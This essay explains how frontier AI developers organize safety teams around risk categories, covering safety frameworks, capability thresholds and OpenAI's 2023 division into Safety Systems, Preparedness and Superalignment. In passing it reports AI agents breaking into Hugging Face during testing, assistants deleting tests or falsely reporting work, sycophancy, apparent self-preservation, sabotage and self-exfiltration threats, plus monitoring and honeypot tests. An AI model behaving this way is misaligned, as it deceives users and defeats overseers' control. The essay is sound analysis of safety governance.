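# How risk categories shaped the organization of safety teams at frontier AI developers

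## What safety teams do and which risk categories they use

A frontier developer is a company that trains general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability. The best known are OpenAI, which makes the GPT models behind ChatGPT; Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini; and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Meta, xAI and Microsoft also train large models. All of these companies have teams that work to keep the models from doing harm, and many of the divisions between teams are based on kinds of harm. One team may study whether a model could help someone build a weapon, while another studies whether the model might deceive its developers.

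A risk category is a named class of harm that a company uses to sort its safety work. Some companies may have planned their teams around their list of categories. In other cases, a team may have grown out of the founders' interests, the needs of a product or the wording of a law, with the category added later as a label.

### One model from training to release

OpenAI's model Astra, which the company prepared for release in September 2026, is a convenient example. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment (employees use it for practical work) and external deployment (the public can use it). A model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. Safety work happens at several points in this process.

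Safety work starts with training. After a model has learned from a vast body of text, its developer trains it further to be helpful, tell the truth and refuse certain requests. OpenAI describes the behaviour it wants in a public document, the Model Spec. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, the company reorganized that document in October 2026 around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation, and conceded that its current models do not yet fully reflect them. A written standard is therefore poor evidence of how a model behaves, so someone also has to check the model itself.

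Some of that checking looks for dangerous abilities. Testers, including red teams (groups that deliberately provoke dangerous abilities or failures), try to find out the most a model could do, which is often more than ordinary users will ever see. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that Astra, given the right tools and access, could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

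A finding like that calls for safeguards in the product. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) lists typical ones: extra training to refuse harmful requests, account moderation, user verification, payments to outsiders who report weaknesses, and detection of jailbreaks (prompts that bypass a model's restrictions). Developers then monitor use for as long as the model is available, because people keep looking for ways around the safeguards.

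Monitoring used to focus mainly on customers. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while OpenAI was testing them. OpenAI concluded that it should not rely on sandboxes (sealed computing environments) alone, and it now monitors every internal deployment in which a model can use tools. Its mix of protections also changes as a model moves from training to wider use. During training, when the company knows least about how the model will behave, it relies on sandboxes with no live internet access. Once more people have access, it has to rely more on the model's own alignment and the controls around it.

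The last kind of work is research on future models. *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026) describes several examples at Google DeepMind, including a search for ways a weak overseer could give good training incentives to a much stronger AI system, and preparation for models whose step-by-step reasoning people can no longer read. This research is not strictly separate from work on current products. The same team used to avoid Gemini's day-to-day priorities but now works closely with the people who build it.

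### Misuse, misalignment and other kinds of harm

Misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to do harm. For example, a fraudster might have a chatbot write letters in the style of the victim's bank. Frontier developers worry most about misuse on a larger scale, such as using AI to help make a biological weapon or attack a power grid.

Misalignment means that a model pursues aims or acts in ways that its developer did not intend. For example, a programmer asks a coding assistant to make a failing test pass, and the assistant deletes the test. The user had no bad purpose, and the problem is how the model handled the request. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes a severe version, in which AI systems with wide access inside an AI company could sabotage the training of their successors or the evidence about their own safety.

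An accident is harm caused by a simple error. For example, an assistant might misread a decimal point and tell a parent to give a child ten times the right dose. Accidents and misalignment can be hard for an observer to distinguish, since a misunderstanding and an unwanted goal may produce the same behaviour. Shah and Farquhar describe a model that seemed to be trying to preserve itself, behaviour their team traced to ambiguous instructions.

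Structural risk comes from how many people or companies affect one another, and no single one is to blame. If every employer in a town screens applicants with the same model, a quirk in that model can shut a person out of every job, though no employer chose that. Developers face a similar risk. Anthropic argues that if one company paused to add protections while its rivals carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace for everyone.

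Responsibility work deals with present harms such as bias, privacy violations, misinformation and unsafe content. For example, a responsibility team would handle an image generator that draws only men when a user asks for a doctor. OpenAI's *Safety at every step* lists similar concerns: child safety, private information, deep fakes, bias and elections. The label is a little odd beside the others because it groups harms by when they happen and whom they affect, not by their cause. A deep fake is usually misuse and a biased answer is usually closer to an accident, but the same team may handle both.

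### Safety frameworks, tracked categories and capability thresholds

A safety framework is a developer's published rules for testing models for severe risks and responding to the results. OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), and Google DeepMind's the Frontier Safety Framework. Companies began writing these frameworks voluntarily, but according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organization Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), they laid a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

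A tracked category is a risk category for which a framework requires regular testing against set thresholds. The term is OpenAI's, though the idea fits all three companies. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a risk has to meet five conditions to get onto the list:

- There is a plausible path from the capability to severe harm.
- Testers can measure the capability.
- The harm would be severe, which means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
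- The harm is new, in the sense that nobody could bring it about in the same way with the tools of about 2021.
- The harm would be immediate or beyond remedy.

These conditions keep most responsibility work off the list, however many people bias or fraud may affect.

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer requires specified safeguards. OpenAI has two, High and Critical. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, and Critical if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. OpenAI requires safeguards before release for models at High, and during development for those at Critical. Astra was the first model OpenAI rated Critical, because of its cybersecurity abilities.

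| Framework | Categories with thresholds | Name for the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Preparedness Framework, version 2 (April 2025) | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | High, Critical |
| Anthropic: Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Known and novel chemical or biological weapons; misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings; automated research and development | Capability or usage threshold |
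| Google: Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.1 (April 2026) | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; cyber; harmful manipulation; machine learning research and misalignment | Critical Capability Level, with a lower Tracked Capability Level for some risks |

Google's "Tracked Capability Level" is a threshold for harm that is significant but less than severe, not a tracked category. The OpenAI row may soon be outdated. In August 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was rewriting its framework.

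The table has no separate row for accidents or structural risk, although Google mentions structural risks as one way automated AI research could lead to severe harm. The tracked categories also don't divide neatly into misuse and misalignment. Cybersecurity, for example, involves both. When a model reaches High in that category, OpenAI requires protections against malicious users before external release and, for large-scale use inside the company, protections against the model itself. If a company assigned cybersecurity only to a misuse team, it would not be obvious who was responsible for the protections against the model.

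OpenAI also keeps a second list of risk categories, in large part because of the law. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written in response to California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, covers cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The framework also sets a far lower threshold for severe harm than the first list does, including a single incident with more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars in losses.

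### What a category can give a team

For a given risk category, a company can give a team a mandate, tests, resources and authority over a release. The team may well get only one of these.

A safety team's mandate is the set of problems its company assigns to it. In October 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Preparedness whose mandate was nearly a list of risk categories: individualized persuasion; cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; and autonomous replication, meaning a model that can copy itself and keep itself running. Other mandates have little to do with risk categories. On Anthropic's *Research* page, the Interpretability team's task is to understand how language models work internally, a method that could be used against several risks. The same page assigns cybersecurity, biosecurity and autonomous systems to the Frontier Red Team, which looks more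 like a list of risks.

The people who design and run the tests decide in practice what counts as evidence that a model is dangerous. At Google DeepMind, Shah and Farquhar's team assesses models for stealth (the ability to get round oversight), while partner teams published the work on testing for manipulation and cyberattack. A risk category can have hardly any tests before release. OpenAI includes harmful manipulation in its governance framework but considers monitoring after release a better way to address much of it than testing beforehand. A team with that category would probably spend its time on investigations and have little to report when the company decides whether to launch a model.

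Resources are mainly staff and compute, meaning processing time on the specialized chips used for training, experiments and monitoring. Safety work can use a lot of compute. Constantin put the compute overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20 percent, capacity that product and research teams also want.

The people who test a model often don't have the authority to delay its release, attach conditions to it or stop it. Under OpenAI's formal process, the team that finds a danger supplies evidence but doesn't decide the response. An internal body called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence on a model's capabilities and safeguards and makes recommendations to the company's leadership. The leadership can approve or reject them, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions.

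Later sections take mandates, tests, resources and authority in that order.

### What the evidence can support

Frontier developers rarely publish full organization charts, so most knowledge of their internal structure comes from documents that people wrote for some other purpose.

Company posts are reliable evidence of a team's name, head and announced purpose on a given day. OpenAI's 2023 post, for example, names Aleksander Madry as the leader of Preparedness. They are much weaker evidence that the team later got the people it wanted or that anyone listened to it. Accounts by team members are more detailed but also slanted. Shah and Farquhar credit the Frontier Safety Framework with a key role in keeping Google alert to severe risks, and they are well placed to know, but they are also judging their own work. Their remark that frontier safety work has since spread across a huge number of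 Google teams is easier to accept because it does little to make them look more important. Undated web pages need more care, since a company can change them without notice.

Frameworks and governance documents are good sources on formal roles. OpenAI lists the Head of Preparedness and the Head of Safety Systems among those who may propose changes to its governance framework. This is decent evidence that both posts formally existed when the company issued the document, but it doesn't show who held them, or whether anyone did. Some documents are even less specific. In its governance section, Google states that it has clearly allocated responsibility for assessing and mitigating risks, but it names no team.

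Job advertisements can be useful because a company has to tell applicants roughly what they would do and sometimes to whom they would report. But they show only what the company intended, and it may never fill the post. System cards, the reports that developers publish alongside new models, describe which tests a company ran and what it found. They may credit a team or an outside tester, but they seldom identify people who argued unsuccessfully for a delay.

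Court testimony is useful because witnesses are under oath and face hostile questioning, and it can reveal budgets or disputes that companies would not publish. But witnesses answer questions relevant to the lawsuit, often years after the events, and many have a stake in the result.

Press reports based on unnamed sources are often the first sign of a reorganization, and sometimes the only one. Readers cannot judge what the source saw or wanted, and two outlets may have spoken to the same person. Such a report deserves more weight when a document or a named employee supports it. A company's denial also needs close reading, because "we did not close the team" and "the team's work continues" are different claims.

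Outside checks are beginning to appear. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, introduces four organizations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) that will work within the company to examine its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. Their assessments may well settle some disputes about whether a safeguard works. Because they cover only the models and the protections around them, questions about how many people each team had and who overruled whom will probably still depend on the older kinds of evidence.

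## Dividing safety work by time horizon, by risk type or by research method

A company can divide its safety work among teams in three main ways. It can divide the work by time horizon, with separate teams for today's products, the next models and superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person). It can divide it by risk type, such as biology, cybersecurity, misalignment and social harm. Or it can divide it by research method, with one team studying how models work internally, another developing ways to supervise them, another running tests and another enforcing the usage rules.

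Three hazards illustrate the differences. In one, a user asks a chatbot for help growing a dangerous pathogen. In another, a coding assistant reports that it ran all the tests on a program when it ran none. In the third, a lonely user talks to a chatbot every evening, and its replies encourage him to rely on it instead of his friends.

### By time horizon

A safety team for current products works with the people who build and run them, and it has to know how customers behave. It can measure both that behavior and the effect of its fixes. OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that about 0.15 percent of weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. By comparing real conversations before and after a fix, it also estimated that replies falling short of its standard on emotional reliance had dropped by about 80 percent.

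A safety team assigned to the next models works with the people who train them. It can test early versions, but it has to guess how much more capable the finished models will be.

A superintelligence team has no superintelligent system to examine, so its members need research skill more than product knowledge and work mostly with other researchers. They have to test their ideas on stand-ins, such as today's models. In debate, for example, two copies of a model point out flaws in each other's answers while a human judges. If debate helps people judge today's models, that is only indirect evidence that it would work on a far more capable one.

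Dividing safety work by time horizon becomes difficult when the horizons shrink. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) set out Google DeepMind's safety research plan for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI at least as capable as people at most cognitive tasks. They found it plausible that developers would build powerful AI systems by 2030, and that AI could then speed up its own development and leave little time to react. They therefore favoured "anytime" protections, which a developer can quickly add to its existing training process, and left slower foundational research out of the plan. Samuel Albanie, a co-author, said on the AXRP podcast (Filan, 2025, *45*) that the company still kept some variety in its research because nobody knows how much time there is, though some of those projects would not make much sense in the fastest scenarios.

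Shah and Farquhar gave two main reasons why their team at Google DeepMind had moved closer to current products by July 2026. First, today's models are probably similar enough to the ones that will greatly accelerate AI research for alignment progress to carry over. Second, if near-future Gemini models do that research themselves, someone will need to align those models. A company with separate teams for products and the distant future would then have two teams that could each claim the same work.

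### By risk type

A team that works on one type of risk needs experts in that subject and often has to find them outside the company. A biology team has to know which steps in making a pathogen are hard for a novice. For its work on mental health and emotional reliance, OpenAI consulted more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors, who wrote ideal answers and rated ChatGPT's replies.

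Such a team can write tests for a specific harm, though the results may be less exact than they look. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about emotional reliance, OpenAI's automated test scored the updated GPT-5 model as 97 percent compliant with the company's standard, up from 50 percent. But when clinicians rated replies on mental health, suicide and emotional reliance, they agreed only 71 to 77 percent of the time, so any given clinician might approve of fewer than 97 percent of the replies.

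Misalignment is even harder to measure. Shah and Farquhar wrote that a project to test for it is usually important or tractable, but not both. Their team has built "honeypot" tests, which give a model a realistic opportunity to sabotage something and record whether it does. They expect these tests to catch early schemers at best, and probably not very competent ones.

The main weakness of dividing safety teams by risk type is that many hazards belong to more than one type. Google DeepMind's researchers encountered this problem when they classified the risks.

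### Google DeepMind's four risk areas

Shah and colleagues sorted risks mainly by who, if anyone, intends harm, because a developer needs different protections against a hostile user than against a hostile AI system. Their four areas were misuse, misalignment, mistakes (their word for accidents) and structural risks, such as a gradual loss of human control as AI systems take over more political and economic decisions.

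*Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes misalignment from mistakes by whether the system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent. It gives the example of a misaligned system that, when asked to book cinema tickets, hacks the ticketing system to get seats that are already taken. An AI agent that overloads a power line because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance has only made a mistake.

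Shah and colleagues use "knowingly" more broadly than people do in everyday speech. They count a model as knowing the reason for its behaviour if that reason lies in the model or its training, even if the model could not state it. A lending system that marks down applicants from minority groups is therefore misaligned, as is a sycophantic chatbot, which tells users what they want to hear. But a chatbot that jokes about death to a user who hasn't mentioned being at a funeral is making a mistake, because it had no way to know about the funeral.

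Under this definition, misalignment includes some problems that companies treat as responsibility work, such as bias. But the research plan covers only what could significantly harm humanity, so it excludes most everyday bias. Dragan and colleagues describe Google DeepMind's work on bias and harmful content as complementing AGI safety.

The plan focuses on misuse and misalignment. Shah and colleagues left out mistakes because they thought ordinary safety engineering, such as testing and staged release, would make severe accidents much less likely. Defences against a deliberate attacker should also stop many accidents. They allowed for exceptions in military use and in scientific research, where a system might invent a dangerous technology without recognizing the danger. They left out structural risks because each tends to need its own solution, often a new norm or institution that a single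 developer can't easily create.

These are fair reasons for limiting a technical research plan, but they would be weaker reasons for having no team on structural risks, because a company's products can worsen problems it cannot solve alone.

Shah and colleagues also warned that their areas overlap and don't cover everything. For example, a misaligned model might persuade a criminal to help it copy itself out of the company, and they would apply protections against both misuse and misalignment. The plan calls for monitoring and restricted access against both hostile users and hostile models, so separate misuse and misalignment teams could easily build two versions of the same monitor.

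Safety teams divided by risk type could work against each other. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) argued that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, roughly because a model that reliably does what people want is also more useful to someone who wants to cause harm. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung thought alignment methods without this side effect were possible in principle. Their argument concerns future AGI and is not evidence of a conflict between existing teams, but it suggests that a misalignment team could meet its goals while making a misuse team's job harder.

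### By research method

A method team needs people who know a technique well, and it depends on other teams for problems to apply it to. It can often measure its technical progress precisely. In research on amplified oversight, which uses AI to help people supervise AI, Shah and Farquhar's team studied people checking whether AI-written statements were true. Evidence gathered by an AI system helped them a lot, but also showing them the system's reasoning and confidence could make them trust it too much, which lowered their overall accuracy. This finding is useful to anyone who employs human reviewers, but another team has to apply it before it makes a product safer.

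A team organized around a research method can make progress without being responsible for reducing any particular harm. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had focused on sparse autoencoders, a technique for breaking a model's internal activity into parts that people can try to understand. When the team applied the technique to practical tasks, the results were mostly negative, and it moved most of its effort to other work.

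In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) wrote that the team he leads now works on concrete safety problems instead of trying to understand a model completely. The team checks its progress on proxy tasks, which stand in for the real goal. He pointed to work at Anthropic in which a simple adjustment to a model's internal activity was more effective than complex methods. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, he and his colleagues wrote that they also choose problems to which interpretability researchers are especially well suited.

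One such problem was misuse, and the team helped build probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, into Gemini's protections against it. A probe can flag a suspicious conversation, but someone still has to decide what counts as suspicious and how to respond, which requires knowledge of the risk as well as the method.

### Who would own each hazard

The table assigns the three hazards to the teams described at the start of this section. The assignments are illustrative and don't describe any company's actual structure.

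| Hazard | By time horizon | By risk type | By research method |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user seeks help with a pathogen | Two owners: present products blocks the request; next models tests how much a newer model could help | One owner: biology | Two owners: evaluation tests the ability; enforcement blocks the user |
| A model misreports its own work | Two owners: present products fixes the fault; superintelligence studies it as an early form of deception | One owner: misalignment. No owner if it was a mistake | Two owners: oversight looks for ways to catch false reports; interpretability looks for their cause |
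| A chatbot fosters emotional dependence | One owner: present products | One owner: social harm. No owner if the company lists only severe risks | No owner: the user breaks no rule, and evaluation may have no test for it |

At least one team is always responsible for the pathogen request. Where two teams are responsible, they do different jobs, and the company mainly has to make sure they share what they learn. Shared responsibility is a bigger problem for the false report, because the product team may treat it as a research question while the researchers treat it as an ordinary bug. Emotional dependence is the easiest hazard to miss. Even Google DeepMind's four areas split it up. Sycophancy counts as misalignment, while Shah and colleagues list AI companions that distract people from real relationships under structural risks.

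In April 2025, an OpenAI update made the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT markedly more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the safety tests that could block a launch focused mostly on malicious users. The company used its tests for deception and hallucination (confident false statements) more to track progress than to stop a release. No launch test measured sycophancy. Some of the company's researchers were studying emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the launch process.

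Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway, because its other tests looked good and the users in a small trial liked it. The company began withdrawing the update on April 28, three days after completing the release.

OpenAI's account describes tests but includes little about teams, so it isn't enough to show that the lack of an owner caused the failure. It does show that the company could have people working on a hazard without making their findings part of the release decision.

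OpenAI then promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, and in October 2025 it added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests. The new test checks whether the model's replies break OpenAI's policy on unhealthy emotional dependence. This is much easier than checking whether users become dependent, which would probably require following them over time.

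A general evaluation team could still miss the problem if it looked only at averages and didn't know which subjects to examine separately. Anthropic found sycophancy in 9 percent of the conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance, but in 25 percent of those about relationships and 38 percent of those about spirituality, according to a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his blog in May 2026.

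### How developers combine the schemes

Organization theorists have names for similar choices in ordinary companies. A functional structure groups people by specialism, as method teams do. A divisional structure groups them by product or market. Risk-type teams resemble divisions because each team is responsible for a particular result. In a matrix structure, people report to both the head of their specialism and the head of a product or project.

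The theory predicts that functional teams will need someone to combine their work, and that divisions will duplicate specialists. Both predictions can be roughly checked. OpenAI created a body to combine its teams' work, the Safety Advisory Group. When the group was still planned, Madry (2023) said in *Preparedness @ OpenAI* that it would include people from all three of the company's safety teams, as well as from product and research. But he distinguished those teams mainly by who does the harm, not by specialism, so a functional structure can't be the only reason to need such a body, and hazards that cross risk types create the same need.

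The evidence on duplication is also mixed. Google DeepMind has different teams testing for stealth, manipulation and cyberattack, which fits the theory. But these tests require different knowledge, so one central team might have to hire much the same people.

The theory predicts that teams in a matrix organization will dispute whose priorities come first. The Gemini probes could have caused such disputes because they required changes to many parts of Google's production systems. These disputes seldom become public, so outsiders can't easily test the prediction.

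In practice, developers mix the schemes. Shallow Review's *Google Deepmind*, an outside group's summary of the company's safety work, lists teams for interpretability and amplified oversight, which are methods, beside one for loss of control, which is a risk. It also lists a mitigations team, whose work ranges from training models to refuse harmful requests to banning accounts. A model that misreports its own work could concern at least three of the listed teams. Users' emotional dependence on a model doesn't clearly belong to any listed team and would more naturally fall to Google DeepMind's separate responsibility staff.

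## OpenAI's 2023 division into Safety Systems, Preparedness and Superalignment

By the end of 2023, OpenAI had three safety teams. Safety Systems handled models already in use, Preparedness assessed the dangers of the most capable new models, and Superalignment worked on how to control superintelligence. OpenAI assembled this structure over about six months, and each team had a different origin.

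### How OpenAI arrived at three teams

In 2022, OpenAI's alignment team had two halves, which Jan Leike, the company's head of alignment, described in Filan's podcast interview *24 - Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023). Practical alignment worked on the company's most capable models, especially GPT-4, while scalable alignment worked on problems that would appear only with later models. Then ChatGPT became a big product that needed a lot of further training, and Leike said the alignment team was never the place for that work. Practical alignment moved to many other teams, where he estimated it probably occupied more than a hundred people. Scalable alignment more or less became Superalignment.

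OpenAI announced Superalignment on 5 July 2023, led jointly by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of its co-founders. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) set a goal of solving the core technical problems in four years and pledged 20 percent of the computing power the company had secured so far. It also listed work that would continue separately, including work on the safety of current models such as ChatGPT and on the risks of misuse, disinformation, bias and overreliance.

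Dave Willner, the head of the trust and safety team, which handled some of those problems, stepped down the same month. He had run the team since February 2022, according to NDTV. TheWrap's *OpenAI's Head of Trust and Safety Steps Down for Advisory Role* reported that he wanted more time with his family and planned to stay on as an adviser. His stated reasons did not concern the company's structure.

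When OpenAI announced Preparedness in October, it linked the team to the voluntary commitments on safety, security and trust that it and other AI developers had made in July, and to the United Kingdom's upcoming AI Safety Summit. *OpenAI's Approach to Frontier Risk* (2023), a progress report for the summit, presents Preparedness and Superalignment together as investments in research on severe risks. *Introducing Superalignment*, however, mentions neither the commitments nor the summit. OpenAI used both teams as evidence that it was keeping its commitments, but it did not claim to have created either team because of them.

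OpenAI had identified most of the risks on Preparedness's list before it formed the team. Before GPT-4's release, outside red-teamers tested whether the model could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, whether it could replicate itself, and whether giving it tools created dangers. According to the progress report, GPT-4 shortened some research into such weapons by several hours. It could explain some software flaws but was poor at exploiting them. The Alignment Research Center, an outside group, found early versions ineffective at replicating themselves. OpenAI later built a team around many of these risks, which is decent evidence that risk categories shaped this part of the structure. Superalignment owed more to the older split between present and future models, which ChatGPT's success had widened.

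OpenAI published the full three-team scheme on 18 December 2023, together with the first version of its Preparedness Framework. According to The Decoder's *How OpenAI aims to prevent catastrophic AI risks*, Safety Systems dealt with current models, Preparedness with frontier models and Superalignment with superintelligence.

### What happened to trust and safety

The claim that these teams replaced trust and safety comes from a press report published the same day, The Information's *OpenAI Overhauls Content Moderation Efforts as Elections Loom* (2023). Erin Woo and Stephanie Palazzolo wrote that in the weeks after Sam Altman's return as chief executive, OpenAI appeared to have quietly given up a months-long search for Willner's successor. They described the old team's job as preventing the company's models and products from producing disinformation, hate speech and other harmful content.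 A short news item about their report, Techyes' *OpenAI split its trust and safety team* (2023), added that OpenAI was replacing the division with Safety Systems, Superalignment and Preparedness.

OpenAI had announced Superalignment and Preparedness before December, and its October progress report for the summit listed Safety Systems among its existing efforts. "Replacing" is therefore slightly misleading, since the company didn't create the three teams in December to fill the gap. Two of them were also unlikely successors. Superalignment's founders had excluded disinformation and bias from its work, and Preparedness dealt only with catastrophic risks, which would exclude most hate speech.

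Safety Systems probably inherited the largest share of the old trust and safety team's work. In slides about the 2024 elections, OpenAI (2024) described a joint effort by its safety systems, threat intelligence, legal, engineering and policy teams to investigate and address abuse. That is roughly what one would expect if OpenAI had divided the old team's work among several teams. The slides don't prove that OpenAI formally closed the trust and safety division, and some of the same people may have kept doing the same work under new managers. The change seems to have had more to do with an unfilled post and a reorganization after Altman's return than with a new theory of risk.

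### The work of each team

OpenAI said less about Safety Systems than about its two new teams. In the summit report, it said the team did research and engineering so that the company could release its best models safely. A news article, *OpenAI Revamps Safety Protocol*, gave protecting users' privacy and preventing false information as examples of this work. Lilian Weng led the team until Johannes Heidecke succeeded her in 2024, according to TNW, a technology news site. The team mainly built protections into products, and OpenAI did not publish a list of tracked risk categories for it.

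Preparedness had the most explicit mandate. OpenAI wanted the team, led by Aleksander Madry, to cover everything from near-future models to those with AGI-level abilities. Its four initial risk categories included individualized persuasion and autonomous replication.

The categories soon changed. The *Statement of Aleksander Mądry, Head of Preparedness, OpenAI* (2023), written for a US Senate forum on 6 December, listed "model autonomy" in place of autonomous replication. Twelve days later, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) defined autonomy to include AI research as well as replication. "Individualized persuasion" became "persuasion", a category that also covered fixed content such as articles. Both changes widened the team's mandate, but OpenAI announced no change to the team.

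OpenAI gave three reasons in the framework for sorting risks this way:

- A model may need special prompts or extra training to show its full ability in one field, so testers should examine each field separately.
- Each field needs its own experts to design tests and monitoring.
- Separate categories allow narrower protections, so the company has less need for broad and disruptive ones.

The company conceded that the risks interact and that it had grouped some of them for "operational efficiencies". The practical needs of a testing team therefore probably helped determine the boundaries between categories, while the risks determined what Preparedness worked on.

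The Preparedness team regularly produced test results, forecasts and a monthly report to the Safety Advisory Group, the company's leadership and its board. It also had to look for "unknown unknowns", severe risks not yet on the list, and argue for adding them. To find some, it ran a public competition that gave each of ten winners $25,000 in credits for using OpenAI's models. The winning entries included ways to cause plane crashes by interfering with radio signals and to set off a financial crisis. About 70 percent of entrants raised a danger already on the list, that malicious people could use OpenAI's models to become more persuasive. OpenAI denied an August 2026 report that it had disbanded the team (TNW, *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026).

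OpenAI organized Superalignment around a research problem rather than a list of risks. The company had trained ChatGPT partly by having people rate its answers and rewarding the kinds they preferred. Sutskever and Leike argued that this would fail with superintelligence, because people couldn't reliably judge what a much smarter system was doing. They wanted to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a person, check that it was trustworthy, and then use many copies of it to work out how to align more capable systems.

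One of the plan's three parts was training. The team would use AI systems to help people judge difficult work, and would study how a model trained on tasks that people can check behaves on tasks they can't. In an early experiment of this kind, which Leike described, the researchers called a problem easy if a small model got it right, then looked for ways to make a large model more accurate on the harder problems too. Another part was checking, in which the team would automate the search for bad behaviour and for suspicious patterns inside the model.

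The last part was to deliberately train misaligned models and see whether the team's methods detected them. Leike wanted to give such models harmless secret goals, such as getting a person to say a certain catchphrase. The researchers could record how much help a model needed to lie consistently, and use this to estimate how close ordinary models were to doing it unaided.

Leike named two main threats instead of tracked categories: systematic deception, and self-exfiltration, in which a model copies itself out of the company's control. The team hoped to share its methods with other developers. It did not yet have a model capable of doing the research, and Leike said GPT-4 was "just not smart enough". OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, as Axios reported in *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024), less than a quarter of the way through its four years.

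### Madry's three kinds of danger

In a talk on 9 December 2023, Madry placed the teams on a spectrum, with Safety Systems at one end, focused on bad people exploiting OpenAI's own systems, and Superalignment at the other, focused on bad AIs harming people. Preparedness covered the remaining dangers, which he described as "bad people doing bad things with AI", and studied how they would change over time.

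Madry called the division a spectrum, but his account sorts the work in two ways. Superalignment differs from the other teams in the type of risk it addresses, which is harm caused by the AI system rather than by a person. Safety Systems and Preparedness both address harm caused by bad people, and Madry distinguished them by whose systems those people use and, more importantly, by change over time. The scheme that OpenAI published nine days later relied almost entirely on time, or at least on how advanced the models were.

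The table puts Madry's risk types beside the stages in the published scheme.

| Models | People use AI to do harm | The AI system itself causes harm |
|---|---|---|
| Current | Safety Systems | No team named |
| Frontier | Preparedness | No team named, though Preparedness tested for autonomy |
| Superintelligence | No team named | Superalignment |

A full division by both time and risk type would assign a team to each of six combinations, but OpenAI had only three teams. This isn't necessarily a mistake, since Madry was giving a short talk and Preparedness's mandate did extend to AGI-level models. But the combinations without a clear team include real problems. Leike said that a good future also required governance to prevent misuse of powerful AI, and he worried about systems that obey corporations whose aims conflict with everyone else's. He told Filan that Superalignment dealt only with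 the technical problem of aligning one AI system with one set of human values.

### Where the boundaries were unclear

Suppose ChatGPT had begun to deceive its users in late 2023. This could have happened without a superintelligence or anyone acting maliciously. The teams that had taken over practical alignment could have retrained the model. Safety Systems could also reasonably have claimed responsibility, because its job was to make current models safe to release, and TNW later described Heidecke's work there as including model alignment.

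Preparedness was responsible for the deception tests, although Superalignment regarded deception as one of its central threats. OpenAI grouped these tests under persuasion, alongside tests of social engineering (tricking people into giving up information or access). Leike wanted Superalignment's methods to help align GPT-5, partly to find out whether the research was useful, so the team's work was never entirely about systems far in the future.

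In a December post quoted in SiliconANGLE's *New OpenAI safety team will have power to block high-risk developments* (2023), OpenAI said Preparedness would work with Superalignment to track "emergent misalignment risks". This was a sensible arrangement for spotting misalignment, but it did not settle who had to fix a misaligned current model or who would be accountable if nobody did. OpenAI's framework also required dependable evidence that the most dangerous models would not begin severely harmful tasks unless someone told them to, but it did not name the team that should supply that evidence.

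Autonomous replication is the category that most clearly doesn't fit Madry's description of Preparedness. A criminal could use a self-copying model to run attacks that are hard to shut down, and the framework mentions this kind of misuse first. But OpenAI also called autonomy a prerequisite for self-exfiltration and self-improvement. A model would reach the highest risk level if it could survive and replicate outside the company with minimal human instruction. The main worry would then be a bad AI, which was supposed to be Superalignment's subject.

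Preparedness was formally responsible for the tests for dangerous abilities. Leike had said in July that OpenAI's governance team was working on such tests, so another team was probably doing part of this work before Preparedness existed. He also expected to measure how good models were at self-exfiltration before trusting them with alignment research. The most workable division is between ability and inclination, with Preparedness finding out whether a model can escape and Superalignment trying to make sure that it would not be inclined to, although OpenAI never described the division that way. The Security team's job was to stop the model from escaping or being stolen, whatever its inclinations.

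OpenAI described duties for both Preparedness and Safety Systems before and after a model's release, although the release date should have made the boundary between them simpler. Before release, Preparedness tested the model and asked Safety Systems and other teams which protections they recommended. After release, Safety Systems presumably ran most of the everyday protections, but Preparedness remained responsible for the model's risk ratings and had to update them with information about real misuse. The two teams were also to develop monitoring together.

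Preparedness had good reason to stay involved after a model's release. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, argued that no small team, however skilled, can find everything a model can do the way internet users will once it is released. If so, some of the best evidence about a model's dangers would reach the people monitoring its use, and Preparedness would need that evidence to correct its earlier ratings.

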